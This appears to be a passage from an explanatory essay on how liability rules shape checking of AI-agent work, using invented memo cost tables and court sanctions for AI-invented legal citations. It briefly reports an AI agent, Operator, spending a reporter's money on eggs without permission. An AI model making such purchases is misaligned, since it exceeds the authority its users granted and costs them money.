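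### One memo and three levels of checking

Suppose the consultancy also sells short research memos written by an AI agent. All the figures in this example are invented. Four memos in 100 contain a serious error that costs the client £50,000. The consultancy can send a memo out unchecked, spend £200 on a spot check that catches half of serious errors, or spend £900 on a full check that catches 90%. Real checks may catch a much smaller share of omissions.

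| Check | Cost of the check | Average loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Spot check | £200 | £1,000 | £1,200 |
| Full check | £900 | £200 | £1,100 |

The full check has the lowest total, but only just. It costs £700 more than the spot check and prevents another £800 of loss.

The consultancy cares about its own costs, which under strict liability are:

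c + q × p × L

Here c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that a serious error survives it, L is the loss, and q is the chance that the client traces the loss to the error and makes the consultancy pay. If every client who suffers a loss does this, q is 1 and the consultancy's costs match the totals in the table. It then chooses the full check, without a judge having to decide how much checking is enough.

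Under negligence, a judge does have to decide whether the firm was careless. Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The spot check costs £200 and prevents £1,000 of loss, so leaving it out is careless. The full check costs another £700 and prevents another £800, so stopping at the spot check is careless too. A court that applied the formula correctly would therefore lead firms to do full checks, as strict liability does.

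But the court would need every figure in the table, and the margin is only £100. If experts testified that competent firms do spot checks, a judge might well accept that as reasonable care. The consultancy would then spend £200 per memo and leave £1,000 of expected loss with its clients. A full check would cost it £700 more and save it nothing. Strict liability has the advantage of leaving this calculation to the firm, which can measure its own errors, instead of the court.

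### Errors that nobody claims for

Many clients never make a claim. They may blame a bad purchase on the market or decide that a lawsuit would cost too much. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator, an experimental AI agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, a loss hardly anyone would sue over.

Suppose clients claim for only 30% of serious errors. Under strict liability, the consultancy then expects to pay £600 with no check, £500 with a spot check and £960 with a full check, so it chooses the spot check, as it would under a lenient negligence rule. Strict liability would therefore compensate more clients without improving the checking.

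In this example, the consultancy checks fully only if clients claim for more than 87.5% of serious errors, and it does not check at all if they claim for less than 20%. Making errors easier to trace can therefore matter as much as changing the liability rule.

Courts could also multiply the damages. If 30% of clients claim, awarding each of them £166,667 for a £50,000 loss would restore the incentive to do full checks. English courts do not do this for breach of contract, where damages normally compensate the client for its actual loss.

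Another method is to reward whoever finds the error. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The consultancy's clients could negotiate a similar reward, such as a fee refund for any serious error they find, whether or not it caused a loss.

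### Choosing between a junior and an AI agent

The liability rule also affects whether a consultancy uses a junior analyst or an AI agent to write the memo. Suppose the analyst costs £600 per memo and makes careless errors that cost clients £500 on average, for which the consultancy is vicariously liable. The AI agent costs £100 before any checking. The table assumes that every client who suffers a loss makes a claim.

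| | Junior | AI agent with spot check | AI agent with full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost if a spot check counts as reasonable care | £1,100 | £300 | £1,000 |
| Firm's cost under strict liability | £1,100 | £1,300 | £1,200 |
| Cost to the firm and its clients together | £1,100 | £1,300 | £1,200 |

If a spot check counts as reasonable care, the consultancy uses the AI agent and saves £800 per memo. But £1,000 of expected loss moves to its clients, so the consultancy and its clients together are £200 worse off. The consultancy saves this money because it would be liable for a junior's careless error but not for the same error by an AI agent.

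Under strict liability, the consultancy chooses the junior. It would switch to the AI agent with a spot check if the share of memos with a serious error fell from 4% to 3%, because that option would then cost £1,050 in total, £50 less than the junior. However, if only 30% of clients claim, the AI agent would already cost less at the 4% error rate, at £600 compared with £750 for the junior.

Economists distinguish the amount of a risky activity, which they call its activity level, from how carefully people do it. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of a driver who keeps to a reasonable speed on a trip of little value. The driver will probably avoid liability for an accident, and so has no reason to count the risk to others when deciding whether to go.

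The consultancy can have the same problem with memos. Suppose a client values a memo at £700. If a spot check is enough to avoid liability, the consultancy can produce the memo for £300 and sell it for £500. The client also takes on an average loss of £1,000, so the memo does more harm than good even though both sides seem to gain. Under strict liability, the cheapest way to produce the memo costs £1,100, which is more than the memo is worth to the client, so the sale doesn't happen.

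Unlike a pedestrian, this client agreed to the transaction and could have refused if it had known the error rate. The activity-level argument is therefore strongest for clients who cannot judge the risk and for outsiders who never agreed to it.

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Under that requirement, the case for strict liability for AI-written research would weaken as the research became more common, even as its total losses grew. Courts would probably not consider the research dangerous enough anyway, since they have mostly had physical dangers such as explosives in mind.

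### Firms that cannot pay, and firms with insurance

It matters whether the law makes an employer or its employee liable for an error, even though they could agree between themselves who bears the cost. One reason is that employees often can't pay. If only the junior were liable and had £10,000 in savings, most of a £50,000 loss would stay with the client, and the consultancy would have little reason to give the junior more time. Making the employer liable solves this only if the employer can pay.

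Suppose the consultancy sells 1,000 memos a year, has £300,000 and no insurance, and every client with a loss claims. Without checks it would owe £2 million a year, and with spot checks £1 million. Either amount would bankrupt it, so it would lose the same £300,000 in both cases, and the spot checks would cost it another £200,000. Full checks would keep it solvent but cost £900,000. On these figures, the firm does best by not checking at all, even under strict liability. Its owners may still check because bankruptcy would damage their careers.

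Insurance makes sure there is money to pay the client, but it can weaken the consultancy's reason to check. Suppose the policy has a £5,000 excess per claim and a premium that does not depend on checking. Excluding the premium, the consultancy's costs are £200 with no check, £300 with a spot check and £920 with a full check, so it doesn't check.

An insurer can restore the incentive by basing the premium on the type of check. To cover average claims above the excess, it would charge £1,800 per memo without a check, £900 with a spot check and £180 with a full check. With these premiums, the consultancy's costs return to £2,000, £1,200 and £1,100, so it chooses the full check again. The insurer would need evidence that the checks took place, because a consultancy that claimed to do full checks but did only spot checks would save £720 per memo in premiums.

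### Clients who can bargain

A client that knew all these figures could get a full check by bargaining for it, without a court's help. The full check would save the client £800 compared with a spot check and cost the consultancy £700 more, so both would gain if the client paid, say, £750 extra. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain easily will reach such agreements whichever of them the law makes liable, in which case the rule would affect the fee but not how thoroughly the work is checked.

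This is most plausible for a large client with its own lawyers. A small business may not know that 4% of the memos contain serious errors, and the bank in the due diligence case has no contract in which to ask for anything. Even the large client has trouble telling which check it got. A consultancy that promised full checks but did only spot checks would save £700 per memo, so the client should ask for the reviewer's records as well as the promise.

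Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also doubts that bargaining will be enough. Experiments have not adequately confirmed Coase's prediction, and developers cannot fully inform deployers about systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Herbosch therefore thinks liability should encourage developers to improve their products as well as describe them accurately.

### Five ways to allocate the loss

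The table compares what five rules encourage firms to do. Each row covers one rule by itself, although real legal systems combine them.

| Who is liable | Checking | Records | Admitting errors | Better AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | As much as clients or reputation demand | Few, unless clients ask | Costs reputation only | Little demand from careless firms |
| Deployer, if it supervised carelessly | Up to the level courts require | Proof of care, but few notes of doubts | Cheap for careful firms, costly for careless ones | Little demand above the required level |
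| Deployer, strictly | As much as pays for itself, if clients claim | Useful for finding causes, but also useful to claimants | Costly if the client might not notice | Strong demand from firms that expect claims |
| Reviewer, personally | Cautious, within the time the firm allows | Notes that protect the reviewer | Very costly for the reviewer | Little, since the reviewer rarely chooses the AI agent |
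| Developer | Less by the deployer | Detailed logs, if the developer needs a defence | Cheap for the deployer | Strong reason for the developer to improve it |

A rule that holds nobody liable works best when the firm that uses the AI agent also bears the loss. If the consultancy uses a memo to plan its own office move, it already has every reason to check the memo. The rule works badly when the loss falls on a client who cannot see how the firm operates.

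Liability for careless supervision encourages firms to keep records, but selectively. A written doubt can become the client's best evidence, so firms might write less down. This makes it important that courts can draw inferences against a firm when logs are missing.

A strictly liable deployer has a reason to buy a better AI agent. Cutting serious errors from 4% to 3% would reduce the lowest total for checking and losses from £1,100 to £950, because a spot check would then be the cheapest option. If every client claimed, the consultancy would pay up to £150 more per memo for the better product. But if a spot check always protected it from liability, the consultancy would spend £200 with either product and would pay nothing extra for the better one. Developers sell to deployers, so the choice of liability rule could affect what developers build.

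Strict liability does less to encourage firms to admit their errors. Suppose the consultancy finds an error after delivering a memo, and there is a 30% chance that the client will trace a £50,000 loss to it. If the client has not acted yet and a correction would cost £2,000, admitting the error is cheaper than facing an expected claim of £15,000. If the client has already lost the money, admitting the error costs £50,000, compared with an average of £15,000 for staying silent. English law partly offsets this by suspending the time limit for a claim while a defendant deliberately conceals the relevant facts.

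Personal liability makes concealment even more tempting, because the person who has to report the error may lose their career over it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer who had filed them admitted using AI and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

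Judges have tried to reduce this temptation by being more lenient with lawyers who are candid. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes two federal appeals courts that said lawyers would probably or possibly have received lighter sanctions if they had been more open. In an earlier Colorado case, a lawyer found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a more encouraging case, in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had also broken professional rules, but fined only the other two lawyers.

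A reviewer with personal liability might also refuse to approve anything without a full check. That would be useful if the firm had to accept the refusal, but the firm sets the workload and keeps the savings from short reviews. Personal liability therefore works better for an owner like Webb than for an employee in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

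If the developer alone were liable, the consultancy would have no financial reason to do even the £200 check. The developer could improve the AI agent but couldn't easily review each memo. It would have to raise its price to cover up to £2,000 of loss per memo, or make checking a condition of using the product. Developer liability therefore needs some way to make careless deployers pay.

Herbosch proposes such a combination. Victims who did not choose to use the AI agent could sue both the developer and the deployer. The deployer's share of liability would grow with its understanding of the system's limits, so developers would have a reason to explain them. Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, but a well-informed deployer doing a simple task could face something close to it.

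This proposal is in some tension with an earlier part of the article, where Herbosch calls strict liability necessary to give both developers and deployers the right incentives towards victims who can't protect themselves. It also depends on courts setting the deployer's duty correctly, which takes the same information as setting the level of the memo check. It would still be fairly demanding for the consultancy, because a firm that has the contracts and knows its AI agent copies sellers' summaries is much better placed to prevent that error than a doctor who has to interpret an opaque diagnosis.

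Under any of these rules, Herbosch's analysis also gives courts a reason to compare an AI agent with other available products. A standard based only on human performance would stop encouraging improvement once the agent exceeded it.

### The case against wider liability

Wider liability can make firms check too much. Suppose the AI agent improves until only 1% of memos contain a serious error. A spot check is then best, because its total cost is £450, compared with £950 for a full check. But suppose each error that becomes public also costs the consultancy £150,000 in future business, most of which goes to its rivals. The consultancy would then treat each error as a £200,000 loss and choose the full check, wasting £500 per memo. Adding liability to a strong reputational penalty can make the excess checking worse.

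Strict liability can also deprive people of cheap research. Suppose a small business wants a memo about a decision in which an error would cost it £5,000. An unchecked memo costs £100 to produce, and errors in it cost the business £200 on average, so it may be well worth buying. A consultancy that knew how little was at stake could still sell the memo under strict liability, but if it had to price every memo for a possible £50,000 loss, the small business would probably go without. Letting the parties cap liability at £5,000 would solve this, provided the client understood the cap.

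Herbosch adds that AI can benefit people who don't pay for it. Errors in AI-assisted drug research may hurt patients today, but the research may help many more patients later. Developers and deployers who paid for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits might do too little of this research. Herbosch suggests that society could bear some of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. Benefits to people who don't pay are a weak argument for protecting the consultancy, because the client who pays for a due diligence report also receives most of its benefit.

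The effect on competition is a more serious concern. If testing an AI agent properly costs £30,000 a year, that adds £30 per memo for a firm selling 1,000 memos and £300 for a firm selling 100. Large firms can also negotiate better insurance and survive a bad year. Professional bodies could help small firms by publishing test results, but each firm would still need to test the agent on its own kind of files.

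Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that broad tort liability could stop the growth of American software. It cites innovations that were legally shielded from liability, including Covid vaccines and rocket launches. These show that limited liability and innovation can go together, but cars and medicines also developed in industries that faced lawsuits. One compromise the essay discusses is a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practice. In the memo example, a safe harbour that required only a spot check would leave £1,000 of loss with each client even after better checks became cheap.

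The essay's more ambitious idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with harsher terms for a hospital than for a florist. Developers who took part would get a shield against tort claims. This could suit the consultancy and its developer, whose standard terms don't vary with what is at stake. In a comment below the essay, a reader objects that the hard cases involve injured people who have no contract. Contracts could provide for them, according to the essay, but two companies have little reason to be generous to someone outside the negotiation.

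Haykel considers two other alternatives to lawsuits. One would give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This could work for memos if the auditor measured how many serious errors got past the firm's checks, but a review of the firm's written policies would be much less useful. The other is a no-fault scheme that pays victims regardless of who was to blame. It would help clients who can't prove carelessness, but if every firm paid the same levy, none would save money by checking. Haykel sees the real task as combining these approaches with tort law.

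### Have sanctions reduced invented citations?

Court filings partly test the theory, because judges have punished many lawyers for failing to check AI output. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about invented citations and similar errors. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, around 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

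This growth doesn't show that sanctions fail, because lawyers also use AI far more than they did. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% of them with invented cases, and 40,000 the next year, 1% with invented cases, the number of bad briefs would double from 200 to 400 even though the error rate had halved. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for such errors, so they probably catch a larger share.

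Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's collection of confirmed and suspected cases, provisionally attributes 64% of its entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Professional discipline can't take a law licence from someone who doesn't have one, so the non-lawyers' cases are poor evidence of whether it works.

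The American entries involving lawyers still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But the worldwide quarterly count has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth.

Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had about 712 cases at the end of December, so roughly 230 of those older cases, or a quarter, must have been added later. Even a smaller backlog would cancel the drop from the second quarter to the third.

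If the fall is real, sanctions may not be the cause. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The errors may also have become harder to see. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists would miss these, and the opponent might too. The number of recorded cases could therefore have fallen because there are fewer errors or because a smaller share of them is caught.

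A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had challenged. Researchers could then compare error rates before and after a court introduced tougher penalties, and compare the change with that in similar courts that had not. Large-scale checks of citations have already been done in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers in 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The study did not test penalties, but it shows how many errors a count of known incidents can miss.

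The penalties may be too small to give lawyers a reason to check. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in only 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, and the median of those was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour and costs $300. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, the other side notices half the time, and each one noticed always brings a $3,000 fine, the lawyer would lose an average of $150 per unchecked brief, so the fine alone would not justify the check.

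Other consequences can cost much more. The supervisor whom Judge Rankin fined $1,000 in *Wadsworth* later asked to appear in a Massachusetts case. Calvert reports that the judge there refused in May 2026, partly because the lawyer had been sanctioned in Wyoming and had not shown that he had learned from it. If such consequences bring the total cost of being caught to $10,000, the average cost of an unchecked brief rises to $500, and the hour of checking is worth spending.

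### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had far more to lose than $3,000. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of its restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise for invented citations and other errors. The letter came with dozens of corrections to several documents (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors.

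Sullivan & Cromwell's manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and to check all AI output independently before it left the firm. Lawyers also had to complete two training modules before using the tools, and the firm tracked who had finished, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm's ordinary citation check then missed the invented material, along with other errors that seemed at least partly human.

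The economic theory doesn't predict zero errors, so one bad filing doesn't refute it. In the memo example, four in every 1,000 memos would still contain a serious error after a full check. In this case, however, somebody had skipped the AI verification. The firm's reputation was at stake, but the people working on the emergency motion also had a deadline. If a firm wants its incentives to influence how those people work, it has to give them time to check and make it hard to file without checking. The letter did lead the firm to review its other filings in the case, where it found further minor errors, though none from AI.

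The consultancy's reports have no equivalent of the opponent in court, who helped expose these errors. That opponent is well paid to read each filing and gains by finding its mistakes. In the due diligence case, the seller knows about the supply contract but profits if the buyer doesn't. Penalties for careless checking are therefore likely to work less well for private reports than for court filings, unless the client has someone else look for mistakes, for example by paying its accountants to search for missing contracts before it signs.
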